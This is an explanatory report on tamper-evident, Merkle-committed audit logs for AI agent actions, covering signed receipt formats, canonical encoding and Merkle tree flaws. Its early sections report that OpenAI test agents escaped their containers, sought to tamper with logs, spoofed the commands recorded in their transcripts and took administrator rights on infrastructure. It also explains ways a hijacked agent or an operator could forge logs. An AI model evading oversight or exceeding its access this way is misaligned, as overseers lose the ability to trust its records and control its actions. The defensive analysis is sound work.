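# Merkle-committed audit logs for AI agent actions and how tampering with them is detected

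## What agent action logs record and who might alter them

An audit log for an AI agent records what a language model did through its tools, such as editing files, querying databases, and sending emails and payments. In a Merkle-committed log, the logging software also computes one short cryptographic value, the root, from a whole batch of entries. Anyone who holds the root can later check whether an entry in the batch has changed. The technique comes from older work on timestamping documents and monitoring website certificates. Its use for agents is recent and responds to disputes over what they have done, in which one side usually owns the detailed record.

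### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. When Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved on 20 July.

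Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reprinted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. A companion replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact total as 17,613. The investigators matched Hugging Face's platform logs with agent logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, but they could retrieve only some of the agent logs. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected the duration to about four and a half days, though some accounts give five.

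The agents' purpose there is still in dispute. Hugging Face described a single agent whose aim was to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and concluded that their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had different evidence, about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs that included the agents' reasoning.

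OpenAI supplied those transcripts. The investigators could request data but could not pull it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, and nothing in the published accounts suggests any, but a reader who suspected it could not check. If OpenAI had given an outsider a Merkle root for each batch of entries while the agents were running, METR could have compared the transcripts with those roots. The roots would not have restored anything missing from the transcripts, most of which were incomplete. METR put its coverage of the agents' activity on their shared message board at a bit over 90%. The security firm HiddenLayer makes a similar point about the two companies' own accounts, which it calls reconstructions from what the intrusion left behind in logging systems.

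### How an agent acts, and who writes it down

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command. An ordinary program, called the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another request, and this loop can repeat thousands of times. In OpenAI's test environment, the tools included a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer.

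Every request and result passes through the harness, so it is the obvious place to keep a log. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, chooses the harness, stores the log file and usually holds any keys that protect it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that current monitoring tools assume that logs can be changed and that a single party both produces and reads them. This suits an engineer debugging her own software much better than a customer asking what the agent did with the customer's data. Brian Kuan, who wrote a small open-source logging package for agents, argues in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that a vendor should not hand over its own logs and ask to be trusted. He points out that SOC 2, a security audit for service companies, requires an independent auditor for the same reason.

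The rest of this report uses the example of a software company whose support agent takes five actions in one run. The agent reads a ticket (r0), queries a database (r1), deletes a table (r2), sends an email (r3) and closes the ticket (r4). The customer who lost the table wants to know whether the agent deleted it, and if so, whether that was before or after the email. The company's log is the best evidence on both points, but the company may have to pay for the loss, which could give it a motive to alter the log.

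### Hashes, signatures, chains and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash, of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, and finding two inputs that share a hash is infeasible. For SHA-256, a common choice with a 32-byte output, the best general method needs about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

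To make a digital signature, the owner of a key pair signs data with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the recorder, the component that writes the log entries, signs "deleted the table" and someone later changes the entry to "read the table", the check fails. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The statement may still be false, and the same holder can later sign a contradictory one.

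In a hash chain each record contains the hash of the one before it. Writing H for the hash function, the entry for action *i* includes

prev<sub>i</sub> = H(r<sub>i−1</sub>).

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the previous one, so editing a record leaves the next one with a hash that no longer matches. But someone who can write to the whole file can delete a day's records, recompute every later hash, and leave the file consistent again. Kuan's package, halo-record, keeps a chain of this kind, which anyone can verify without a key or an account, but forging it doesn't require a key either. If each record is signed, a forger also needs the recorder's key, which the operator normally has.

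A cryptographic commitment closes the gap. It is a value that binds its author to some data before anyone else sees the data. A forecaster who publishes the hash of a sealed prediction in January cannot swap the prediction in June, because other people already have the hash. A plain hash hides only data that outsiders cannot guess, so short entries need random padding. The last hash of a chain commits its author to every record before it, provided that an outsider has kept a copy of that hash.

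A Merkle tree hashes each entry in a batch, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits to the whole batch, and a few of the intermediate hashes are enough to show that a particular entry is in it.

### Who might alter the log

The agent itself can edit the log with one shell command if the log is a file on the machine where its tools run. The OpenAI agents wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and at least a fifth of those whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in tampering. Several noticed that they could change log files inside their own container, and that the authoritative transcript was somewhere else.

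So the agents tampered with the step before logging. They escaped the container and replaced part of the system that executes tool calls, which meant a transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Those it found were all small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were also visible in the transcripts, though the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. They saw no agent succeed in changing its transcript afterward. The substitutions are more troubling for the design of audit logs, because hashing protects an entry only once the recorder has it, and these entries were already wrong by then.

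A harness can omit or misdescribe an action before the log entry is hashed, sometimes by accident. For example, some of the gaps in METR's transcripts came from container resets, which wiped the most recent activity.

The operator has more access than anyone else because it controls the harness's code, the stored file, the signing key and the clock. After an incident, it can rewrite the log from the first entry and sign every entry with a valid signature. It can change everything except what outsiders already hold.

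An intruder who steals the host's credentials gains much the same powers, but only from the moment of compromise, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call *t*<sub>c</sub> and build their threat model around. Entries from before *t*<sub>c</sub> are honest, and later tampering with them is detectable if their root left the machine before the tampering or if a copy of the log exists elsewhere. From *t*<sub>c</sub> onwards, the intruder can add false entries with the genuine key, and no scheme running on the same machine can guarantee that entries are true. A dishonest operator fits the same model with *t*<sub>c</sub> set before the first entry. No part of the log can then be assumed honest, and early commitments can only expose later changes to what the operator first recorded.

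An agent can also be an administrator of the system that holds its records. According to OpenAI, by 19 July its agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package server where they kept their message board. METR's copy of the board dates from 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

### What counts as tampering

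Bindschaedler and colleagues test for four operations on a log: editing, deleting, reordering and equivocating, which means giving different people different histories. It is more useful here to also list truncation separately, because cutting entries off the end leaves no broken link in the chain, along with actions that never reached the log.

| Act | In the five-receipt example |
|---|---|
| Edit | r2 now describes a query instead of a deletion |
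| Delete | r2 disappears, and r3 follows r1 |
| Insert | an invented approval appears between r1 and r2 |
| Reorder | r3 moves ahead of r2, so the email looks like a warning |
| Cut off the end | the log stops after r1 |
| Show a split view | the customer's copy lacks r2, the insurer's copy has it |
| Never record | the agent deletes the table, but the recorder writes no r2 |

Merkle commitments make a log tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected, but not tamper-proof, because the operator can still edit the file. Write-once storage comes closer to preventing changes, though this too depends on who controls the storage. Writers often blur these terms. An Infosecurity Magazine (2026) article on a new standard for agent records uses "tamper-proof" in a heading and "tamper-resistant" a few paragraphs later. The distinction between tamper-evident and tamper-proof matters in practice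 because somebody must compare the hashes to detect a change.

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since their author committed to them, and it is complete if every relevant action has an entry. METR's investigators treated these as separate questions, estimating how much activity their data covered and asking elsewhere whether anyone had altered it. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned "the full attacker action log", which may have meant only everything the company had. Its later timeline referred instead to the actions its investigators were able to recover. In September outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which drew on traces the agents had left in public and described many behaviours that nobody had reported before.

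Cryptography helps far more with a log's integrity than with its completeness or accuracy. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal, and their guarantee covers only the events that reach the recorder. An entry can also be false without anyone altering it after it is recorded. This would have been true of the substituted commands in the OpenAI transcripts if the harness had hashed and signed them immediately.

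### Where the technique comes from

Ralph Merkle filed a patent on the tree in 1979, as part of a method for digital signatures. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) addressed the problem of an untrusted operator: they set out to stop people from back-dating or forward-dating files even when the time-stamping service colludes with them. They linked the time-stamps in a hash chain. Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) then added trees, so that one published value could cover many documents. In 1999 Schneier and John Kelsey turned to logs on machines that an attacker might capture, and Bindschaedler and colleagues take the limit at *t*<sub>c</sub> from their work. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, put website certificates into public append-only Merkle trees, where a site's owner can spot a certificate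 that nobody should have issued. The agent systems of 2026 add little new cryptography, and Bindschaedler and colleagues call their own primitives standard. These systems add a description of the action itself: the tool, its arguments, the policy in force and the person who approved it. TRACE, the standard that Infosecurity Magazine covered, also ties this record to evidence from the processor about the software that was running. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026, by which time developers had downloaded its reference library nearly 135,000 times. Downloads are a weak measure of use, though, and Kuan told Help Net Security that most of halo-record's adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

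## Turning one action into a signed receipt

A receipt is a signed record of one agent action. In 2026 several engineers proposed standard formats for receipts as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposals have the same basic structure but differ in details that affect how much a customer can learn from a receipt, and sometimes whether a genuine receipt passes its checks.

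### From tool call to record

In the running example, the model's request for r2 names the tool `delete_table` and gives it one argument, `{"table":"orders_acme"}`. Before the tool runs, the harness compares the request with the company's policy. One rule lets the support agent delete tables without asking a person, so the harness passes the request to the database, which deletes the table and reports success. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, gives one of the fullest lists of fields, and a recorder that followed it would write down roughly this:

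| Field | Value in r2 |
|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent-3 |
| Tool | delete_table |
| Arguments | SHA-256 hash of the argument text |
| Policy decision | allowed under rule db-7 |
| Approval | none |
| Outcome | executed |
| Time | 2026-09-14T10:02:44Z |
| Sequence number | 2 (r0 has number 0) |
| Previous receipt | hash of r1 |
| Signature | algorithm, key identifier, signature value |

Toraman's format records both the decision and the outcome in a single "verdict" field, which has seven permitted values, including ALLOWED, BLOCKED, EXECUTED and FAILED. After the tool runs, r2's verdict is EXECUTED, and an optional field records the rule.

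The recorder stores a hash of the arguments because they may be confidential, and receipts are sent to auditors and archived for years. The hash is useful only while somebody keeps the original text. To prove which table the agent deleted, the company gives the customer the arguments, and the customer hashes them and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. Gomes Marques's *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* therefore requires the issuer to keep the original data for as long as it must keep the receipt. A plain hash also gives little protection to arguments that outsiders can guess, such as table names. Toraman allows a keyed hash instead, which nobody can compute without a secret key, so the customer can check it only if the company shares the key.

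*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) requires much less. A record of a policy decision must contain its type, the time, the issuer, the tool's name and the decision, but the hash of the arguments is optional. A conforming r2 could therefore show that a `delete_table` call was allowed without identifying the table or the agent, which would be of little use to the customer in the example.

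### The same data must give the same bytes

Signatures and hashes are computed over bytes, but JSON, the text format these receipts use, can represent the same data as many different byte strings. For example, `{"seq":2,"tool":"delete_table"}` and `{"tool": "delete_table", "seq": 2}` hold the same two facts but have different hashes. If the recorder signs one version and the customer's software rebuilds the other, signature verification fails even though nobody changed the data. A canonical encoding avoids this by permitting exactly one byte string for each record.

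Most of the drafts use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785). It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name, and prints numbers and strings as JavaScript does. It keeps the order of items in a list, because that order may carry meaning.

Numbers cause the most trouble in practice. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, requires RFC 8785 and also offers an optional risk score between 0.0 and 1.0. Suppose that r2 has the maximum score, and that the recorder's programmer used Python's standard JSON library with sorted fields and no spaces, believing this to be equivalent. The recorder and a correct verifier then produce different bytes:

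```
recorder signs:     {"risk_score":1.0,"tool":"delete_table"}
verifier rebuilds:  {"risk_score":1,"tool":"delete_table"}
```

If two programs print the same number differently, the signature on an honest record fails. Both programs print a score of 0.5 the same way, so testing could miss the fault, which would then appear only on the most dangerous actions and look like tampering. Gomes Marques bans floating-point numbers from hashed data for this reason and names common JSON libraries for Python, Go and Java that print them differently. Toraman permits only whole numbers up to 2<sup>53</sup> − 1, because JavaScript stores some neighbouring integers above that limit as the same value.

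Missing values need a rule too. r2 has no approval, so the recorder can either omit the field or write `"approval":null`. A person would read both the same way, but their hashes differ, so a verifier must not swap one for the other.

A lax encoding can also let two readers take different meanings from the same signed bytes. If a record contains the field `table` twice with different values, some parsers keep the first value and others the last. The customer and an auditor might then both verify the record but disagree about which table it names. Toraman requires verifiers to reject duplicate field names.

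CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON, has its own deterministic form. Ordinary CBOR can encode r2's sequence number as `02`, `18 02` or `19 00 02`. The deterministic rules in RFC 8949 allow only the shortest encoding and require fields to be sorted by their encoded bytes. This form is compact and leaves less room for disagreement over numbers, but reading it requires a decoder. Toraman uses it only for the header of an optional signed envelope, and the receipt inside remains canonical JSON.

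The third approach is to hash the record exactly as it arrived. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) does this for the chain. Each receipt is one line of a file, and the next receipt contains the hash of that line's exact bytes. A verifier can check the links without knowing any rules for sorting fields or formatting numbers. Checking the signature still requires such rules. In Sahu's published test record, the transmitted line lists three details as `rule_id`, `tier`, `class`, but the signed bytes list them alphabetically. The draft also fixes its own order for the outer fields, so an RFC 8785 library produces the wrong bytes.

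Hashing exact bytes makes verifiers easier to write but requires whoever stores the log to preserve those bytes. A database that parses JSON on arrival and prints it again on export will often change the spacing or field order, which breaks every affected link even if nobody has tampered with the log. Hashes of a canonical encoding still match after these changes. For a log that stays in a plain file, exact bytes are safer because they remove a class of false alarms. The outer signature on Toraman's envelope also covers the receipt's exact bytes as received.

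### Signing the receipt and linking it to the last one

With C for the canonical encoding, the recorder computes

sig<sub>2</sub> = Sign(private key, C(r<sub>2</sub> without its signature)).

The verifier rebuilds C(r<sub>2</sub> without its signature) and checks it against sig<sub>2</sub> with the public key. Most of the drafts use Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 64-byte signatures.

A signature cannot cover itself, and some formats also leave other parts of the receipt unsigned. Farley signs only the main body, so the algorithm name and key identifier are unsigned. Altering either should make verification fail, but the signer has not asserted either one. Toraman signs both and puts a fixed label in front of the signed hash, so a receipt's signature can't be passed off as a signature on another kind of record.

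In Sahu's design, the signature on each receipt covers seven fixed fields. Companies can add other fields, but the signature doesn't cover them. The next receipt protects these additions because its link covers the whole line before it. The last receipt in a log has no successor, so anyone who can write to the file can change its extra fields without causing a check to fail.

The drafts also differ on whether r2's link to r1 should cover r1's signature. The formats of Farley, Sahu and Sharif include the signature. If the company signs r1 again after changing its key, the hash of r1 changes and r2's link no longer matches, which makes the re-signing visible. Gomes Marques hashes only the signed content of r1, reasoning that the signer vouched for that content and that the verifier checks r1's signature separately. Toraman leaves out the signature value but includes the key identifier.

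An edit to r1's content breaks the link in all five formats, so the choice matters only for re-signing. Even then it makes little difference, because Gomes Marques recommends that each receipt contain a fingerprint of its signing key. Re-signing with a new key would change the fingerprint and therefore the hash.

The verifier also needs the right public key and must not simply take it from the receipt, because a forger can generate a new key pair, sign with it and enclose the matching public key. Farley forbids verifiers to trust an enclosed key unless an independent source confirms it, such as a list of keys on the issuer's authenticated website or a key that the verifier's owner installed in advance. This rule was added after a public test of an earlier draft exposed the weakness. Sahu's receipts carry the public key, but the last step of verification compares it with a copy obtained elsewhere,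 because the earlier steps show only that somebody signed a consistent log.

The issuer's website is a weak source for its public key when the issuer is under suspicion. The software company could publish a new key in October and present a September log newly signed with it. The customer in the example would do better to save the company's public key when the contract begins, so that the company would have to explain any log signed with a different key.

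### Where the signing key lives

The simplest recorder runs inside the agent's process and loads the private key from a file or an environment variable. If the agent can run shell commands with the same permissions, one command may be enough to copy the key. Anyone who controls the agent can then get the key, including an attacker who plants instructions in the ticket that the agent reads in r0. They can use it to sign a version of r2 that names a different table, or an entire run that never happened.

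Sahu therefore places the key with the component that enforces policy, which runs next to the agent but is separate from it. Sharif defines five levels of trust, lets agents record their own actions at the lowest two, and recommends an independent recorder with its own key at the other three. Sharif's draft is inconsistent here, because its verification procedure checks every signature with the agent's public key. A verifier that followed the procedure as written would reject the independent recorder's receipts.

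A daemon, a background program that runs under a different user account, can hold the signing key outside the agent's process, so a hijacked agent cannot copy it. The harness sends the daemon a description of each action, and the daemon adds the link and signs. But the daemon signs whatever description it receives, so a hijacked harness could falsely report that r2 had only read the table.

A gateway closes more of this gap because the call itself passes through it. It receives the request to delete `orders_acme`, forwards it to the database and records what it forwarded. Farley's format is meant for this arrangement, with a proxy between the agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway covers r2 only if the database refuses commands from anywhere else.

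Both designs depend on keeping the agent from reaching the signer. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of their container, so a capable agent may be able to reach a daemon on the same machine. A signer on a separate machine is harder to reach.

None of this restrains the operator, who usually controls the gateway too. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records, but that is true only if whoever runs it has no stake in the outcome. In the example, the company runs both the agent and the gateway.

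### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature on r2 shows that someone with the recorder's key asserted its contents. In a dispute, if the customer has a copy of r2, the company can hardly deny issuing it unless it claims that someone stole or misused the key.

A receipt showing that the deletion was allowed or attempted does not show that it happened. In Toraman's format, EXECUTED means that the harness or gateway dispatched or attempted the action, but the database may still have refused the command or rolled it back. In Farley's format, an "allow" receipt records only permission, and recording the result requires a second receipt after the tool returns. Farley warns that a reviewer may wrongly treat the policy's approval as proof that the agent deleted the table, or the lack of an execution receipt as proof that it did not. Sharif's format can be misread in a similar way, because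 "success" in a record written before the action means only that the policy approved it.

The time in r2 is what the recorder's clock showed, or what the recorder's owner chose to write. The links and sequence numbers fix only the order in which the recorder wrote r2 and r3. If the recorder waited for a slow deletion to finish while the email went out, r3 could come first even though the deletion began earlier. To tell whether the warning came before the loss, a customer would need to know how the recorder handles such cases.

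Approvals are even weaker evidence, because if the company had written "approved by J. Ortiz" in r2, its signature would still have verified. Toraman treats the approver's name as a label that the format does not authenticate. To show that Ortiz approved the deletion, the company would need Ortiz's signature, made with a key the company does not control.

Farley's latest version has an optional field for signed evidence from third parties. This evidence counts as independent only if the signing key belongs to someone outside the recorder's control. The third party signs only a short claim about the evidence, not the tool, the session or the decision. The company could therefore attach the same signed claim to another receipt, so the customer must still judge whether the claim concerns r2.

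### How the 2026 drafts differ

Five of the main drafts had versions dated August 2026: Farley's version 03 (29 August), Sahu's 00, Sharif's 01 (19 August), Gomes Marques's 08 (31 August) and Toraman's 01 (15 August), which calls its format Noa. All are individual submissions, and the IETF has not adopted any of them as a standard. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

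| | Farley | Sahu | Sharif | Gomes Marques | Toraman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | required | required | optional | required | required |
| Link to previous receipt | optional | required | required | required | required |
| Link covers previous signature | yes | yes | yes, if present | no | no |
| Tool arguments | optional hash | required field, contents left open | required hash | required hash of associated data | required hash |
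| Identity of the policy | optional hash | no separate field | optional reference | required hash | optional label or hash |
| Timestamp from outside | not required | not required | optional | required | not required |
| Unknown extra fields | signed with the rest | allowed but unsigned | not banned in general | reserved names for extensions | rejected |

The optional signature in Sharif's format is the most serious weakness in the table, because anyone who can write to the file can forge an unsigned log, as with any bare hash chain. Farley's format makes links optional and has no sequence number, so without links a verifier can't detect that r2 is missing between r1 and r3, even if each receipt is authentic. Toraman requires both a link and a sequence number.

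Gomes Marques has the strictest rules and presents the format as a tighter but compatible version of Farley's. The August versions have diverged, however. Farley writes signatures in hexadecimal and Gomes Marques in base64. Farley's rules require the first receipt in a chain to omit the link, while those of Gomes Marques require a link made of zeros. Farley's version 03 also added a "require_approval" decision for actions that wait for a person, which the Gomes Marques version published two days later does not accept.

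Even software that uses Farley's format differs in what it signs. Gomes Marques found that an earlier version described what the signature covers in two incompatible ways, and that software following each description was in circulation. Version 03 recognises two receipt layouts with different rules for what to sign, and warns that applying the wrong rule makes a correctly signed receipt fail verification.

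There is little evidence of adoption. Eight of the eleven implementations Farley lists come from Farley's own ScopeBlind and Veritas Acta projects. The other three, from Microsoft, Amazon's Cedar project and the Linux Foundation's Sigstore, read receipts, evaluate policies or timestamp receipts, but do not issue them. For now, a customer who receives r2 has to ask which draft and version the recorder followed, because a verifier built for a different one may report an unaltered receipt as altered.

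## Combining a batch of receipts under one root hash

The support agent's run leaves the company with five signed receipts. A Merkle tree reduces the whole batch to a 32-byte root, which an outsider can keep to check later that the company hasn't changed the batch. The outsider could keep copies of the receipts instead, but they may be confidential, and a busy agent produces thousands. If the rules for building the tree are poorly chosen, two different batches can have the same root.

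### The tree for five receipts

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), published as RFC 6962, set out the usual rules. Its successor, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), published as RFC 9162, keeps them. To hash a receipt, the recorder puts a zero byte (`0x00`) in front of it and hashes the result. To join two hashes, it puts the byte `0x01` in front of the pair and hashes the result. It splits any list of two or more entries at the largest power of two below the list's length, finds the root of each part by the same rules, and joins the two roots.

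Five receipts therefore split into four and one. With `||` for joining strings end to end, the recorder computes:

```
h0 = H(0x00 || r0)    and likewise h1, h2, h3, h4

h01   = H(0x01 || h0 || h1)
h23   = H(0x01 || h2 || h3)
h0123 = H(0x01 || h01 || h23)
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4)

              root
             /    \
         h0123     h4
         /    \     |
      h01      h23  r4
      / \      / \
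    h0   h1  h2   h3
    |    |   |    |
    r0   r1  r2   r3
```

Written out in terms of the five leaf hashes, the root is

```
H(0x01 || H(0x01 || H(0x01 || h0 || h1) || H(0x01 || h2 || h3)) || h4)
```

The last receipt has no partner, so its hash, h4, moves up unchanged to the level just below the root. Every five-leaf tree has this shape because the shape depends only on the number of leaves.

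If the company edits r2 to describe a query instead of a deletion, h2 changes, and so do h23, h0123 and the root. The other four leaf hashes and h01 stay the same. If the receipts are also linked, the company must rewrite and re-sign r3 and r4 too, and only h0, h1 and h01 stay unchanged.

To seal the batch, the company signs the root together with the number of entries, here five. The signed statement is called a checkpoint.

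### Why leaves and inner nodes need different prefixes

Without the two prefixes, the input to an inner hash is two 32-byte hashes side by side, and anyone can present those 64 bytes as an entry. Let x be `h0 || h1` and y be `h2 || h3`. The hash of x is h01 and the hash of y is h23, so the three-entry list x, y, r4 has the same root as the genuine batch of five.

A verifier that tried to parse x or y as a receipt would reject it. A receipt with an Ed25519 signature must also be longer than 64 bytes, because the signature alone takes up 64. Bitcoin is more exposed because its tree has no prefixes and a transaction can be exactly 64 bytes long. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* describes an attack on Core Chain, a blockchain that uses Merkle proofs from Bitcoin to calculate its validators' voting power. Core Chain's software checked little more than the lengths of a transaction's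 fields, so about one in four billion randomly generated transactions would produce an inner node that passed as a transaction. An attacker who could also predict the first transaction in each block could have cancelled the validators' voting power. The researchers reported the flaw in March 2024 and estimated that more than $500 million was at risk.

A dishonest operator can use the same trick in reverse, and signatures on the receipts do not prevent it. Before sealing, the company writes a second version of r2 in which the agent only reads the table. It then replaces r2 in the batch with a 64-byte string made of the two versions' hashes. Without prefixes, the hash of that string is also the inner hash that joins the two versions. The company can later prove that either version lies under the root, even if it published the root before the dispute began. An auditor who read the whole batch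 would notice an entry that is not a receipt, but a customer who received a proof for one receipt would not.

This version of the attack takes a lot of computation against Bitcoin's lightweight clients, which check Merkle proofs without reading whole blocks. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) estimates that the main search takes about 2<sup>81</sup> attempts, because the 64-byte string must also be a valid transaction. A company that writes its own log doesn't have to meet that requirement if the log accepts arbitrary entries.

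The input to a leaf hash is prefixed with `0x00` and the input to an inner hash with `0x01`, so the same bytes can't be the input to both. Passing off a leaf hash as an inner hash, or the reverse, would require a hash collision.

A trusted entry count also blocks the attack, because it fixes the tree's shape. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* says that full Bitcoin nodes, which know how many transactions a block contains, reject a tree with transactions below the bottom row. In the five-receipt tree, a genuine proof for r2 contains three hashes, while a proof for a version hidden one level down would need four. The count matters most for designs without prefixes. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their leaves as SHA-256 digests and their inner nodes as hashes of ordered pairs, and mention no prefix for either.

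### The flaw in copying the last leaf

RFC 6962 moves an unpaired hash up the tree unchanged. Bitcoin instead pairs the last hash with a copy of itself whenever a level has an odd number. For three leaf hashes a, b and c, this gives

H(H(a || b) || H(c || c)),

which is also the root of the four-leaf list a, b, c, c.

Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, explained the consequences for Bitcoin that August, once at least 80% of the network had protection. An attacker could repeat some of the transactions in a valid block in a way that left its Merkle root, and therefore its identifier, unchanged. A node rejected the altered block, since the same money cannot be spent twice, but still stored it. The node then treated the genuine block as one it already had, never requested it, and stayed stuck at that point in the chain. This method works on any list whose length is not a power of two, but it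 can only repeat existing entries. Bitcoin's developers fixed the flaw, known as CVE-2012-2459, by making nodes reject blocks with duplicate transactions before storing them. According to Bitcoin Optech, a variation returned in a 2016 release, and developers found and fixed another in 2023.

Some agent logs also copy nodes to fill out the tree. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, copied the last node at odd levels until version 0.106, and logs started under that rule continue to use it. Bindschaedler and colleagues copy the last leaf whenever the count is not a power of two. They usually put 100 events in a batch, so every full batch of that size contains copies.

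Under Bitcoin's rule, the five-receipt batch has the same root whether r4 appears one, two, three or four times. Extra copies of "closed the ticket" would do little harm, but if the last receipt recorded a $500 refund, the company could show an auditor a batch with two refunds and the root would still match.

Sequence numbers close this gap if they are part of the hashed receipt and the verifier checks them. A copy of r4 still has the number 4, whereas a genuine sixth action would have the number 5 and so a different hash. An auditor who reads the whole batch sees the repeated number, but someone who checks a single receipt must compare its number with its claimed position in the tree. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event has a sequence number and a link to the previous event, so an auditor could detect a repeated one. Farley's format has no sequence number and makes links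 optional, so two identical calls with the same timestamp can produce identical receipts. An auditor could not then tell a repeated call from a copied leaf.

The other remedy is to sign the number of entries together with the root. If the signed checkpoint gives five entries, a list of six fails verification even if its root matches. An unsigned count stored next to the log doesn't help, because anyone who adds a duplicate entry can also change the count. Bitcoin has this duplication problem because its block header commits to the root but not to the number of transactions.

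A root built by the RFC rules fixes the number of receipts, since finding another list with the same root is infeasible. But a verifier can't read that number from the 32-byte root, and needs it to interpret a proof for a single receipt. NovaFabric now stores the tree size and the version of the rules with every root, and its verifier rejects a log entry that gives a root without a size. Farley, who uses the RFC 6962 tree to commit to the fields of one receipt, warns about software that assumes a padded tree. For r4, the last of five leaves, the correct proof contains one hash, h0123, but software that assumes padding expects three and would reject the proof.

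### Separate batches, chained batches and one growing tree

An agent that works all year fills many batches. The simplest arrangement gives each batch its own tree with root M<sub>t</sub>, where t is the batch number. A verifier can then prove that a receipt belongs to a particular batch. But if the company loses a whole batch along with its root, a verifier can't detect this from the other roots. Links between receipts help if they continue from one batch to the next. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines per-batch trees with these links in a proxy that checks agents' tool calls against signed permissions. The proxy keeps its records in one long hash chain, periodically computes a Merkle root over the latest batch, and has the root timestamped.

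Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the roots themselves. They commit to

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> || R<sub>t−1</sub>),

and for the first batch, which has no predecessor, they use 32 zero bytes in place of R<sub>t−1</sub>. Suppose the five-receipt run is batch 7. If the company deletes that batch and its roots, an auditor cannot recompute R<sub>8</sub> from M<sub>8</sub> and R<sub>6</sub>, so the gap shows. If the company had dropped r2 before it sealed batch 7, the chain of roots would still verify. The chain also gives no warning if the newest batch disappears, because nothing after it refers to it.

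The arrangement in Certificate Transparency is a single tree that never closes. The log periodically adds all new entries as leaves on the right and signs a new root over everything so far. If the company had sealed after r2 and again after r4, its two roots would have been:

```
root of 3 = H(0x01 || h01 || h2)
root of 5 = H(0x01 || H(0x01 || h01 || h23) || h4)
```

The hash h01 appears in both because a block of two, four or eight leaves never changes once it is full, so the recorder can reuse old hashes. *PDFS* (2018), a data service for blockchain programs, states that adding an entry to a log of n entries takes roughly log<sub>2</sub> n new hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. It takes fewer per entry if the log adds them in batches.

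Chained roots and a growing tree both commit the company to its entire history with one value, but they differ in how much data a verifier needs to connect an old value to a new one. With 1,000 batches of 100 receipts, a verifier needs the 999 later batch roots, about 32 kilobytes, to get from the first chained root to the last. With a growing tree, the verifier needs a consistency proof, which is a set of hashes showing that the later log only adds to the earlier one. For the same receipts, this proof contains at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

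| | Separate batches | Chained batches | One growing tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest root covers | one batch | all batches so far | all receipts so far |
| A missing earlier batch | no sign in the other roots | breaks the chain of roots | changes the newest root |
| A missing newest batch | no sign | no sign without a later checkpoint | no sign without a later checkpoint |
| Connecting the first root to the thousandth | impossible from the roots | 999 hashes | at most 18 hashes |

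The growing tree is the best choice for a log that outsiders check repeatedly over years. Chained batches are simpler to build and adequate when an auditor receives every root anyway. Separate batches are hard to recommend unless the receipts are linked from one batch to the next, because chaining the roots requires only one extra hash per batch.

Even with short proofs, the full log still needs to be checked. NovaFabric recomputes the root from every stored leaf hash to check whether any of them has changed. For a million entries, recomputing the root takes 1.4 seconds and the whole check takes about 1.9 seconds. The project had promised under 200 milliseconds but withdrew that target, partly because a faster check in the style of Certificate Transparency would give a weaker guarantee.

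### How long a batch stays open

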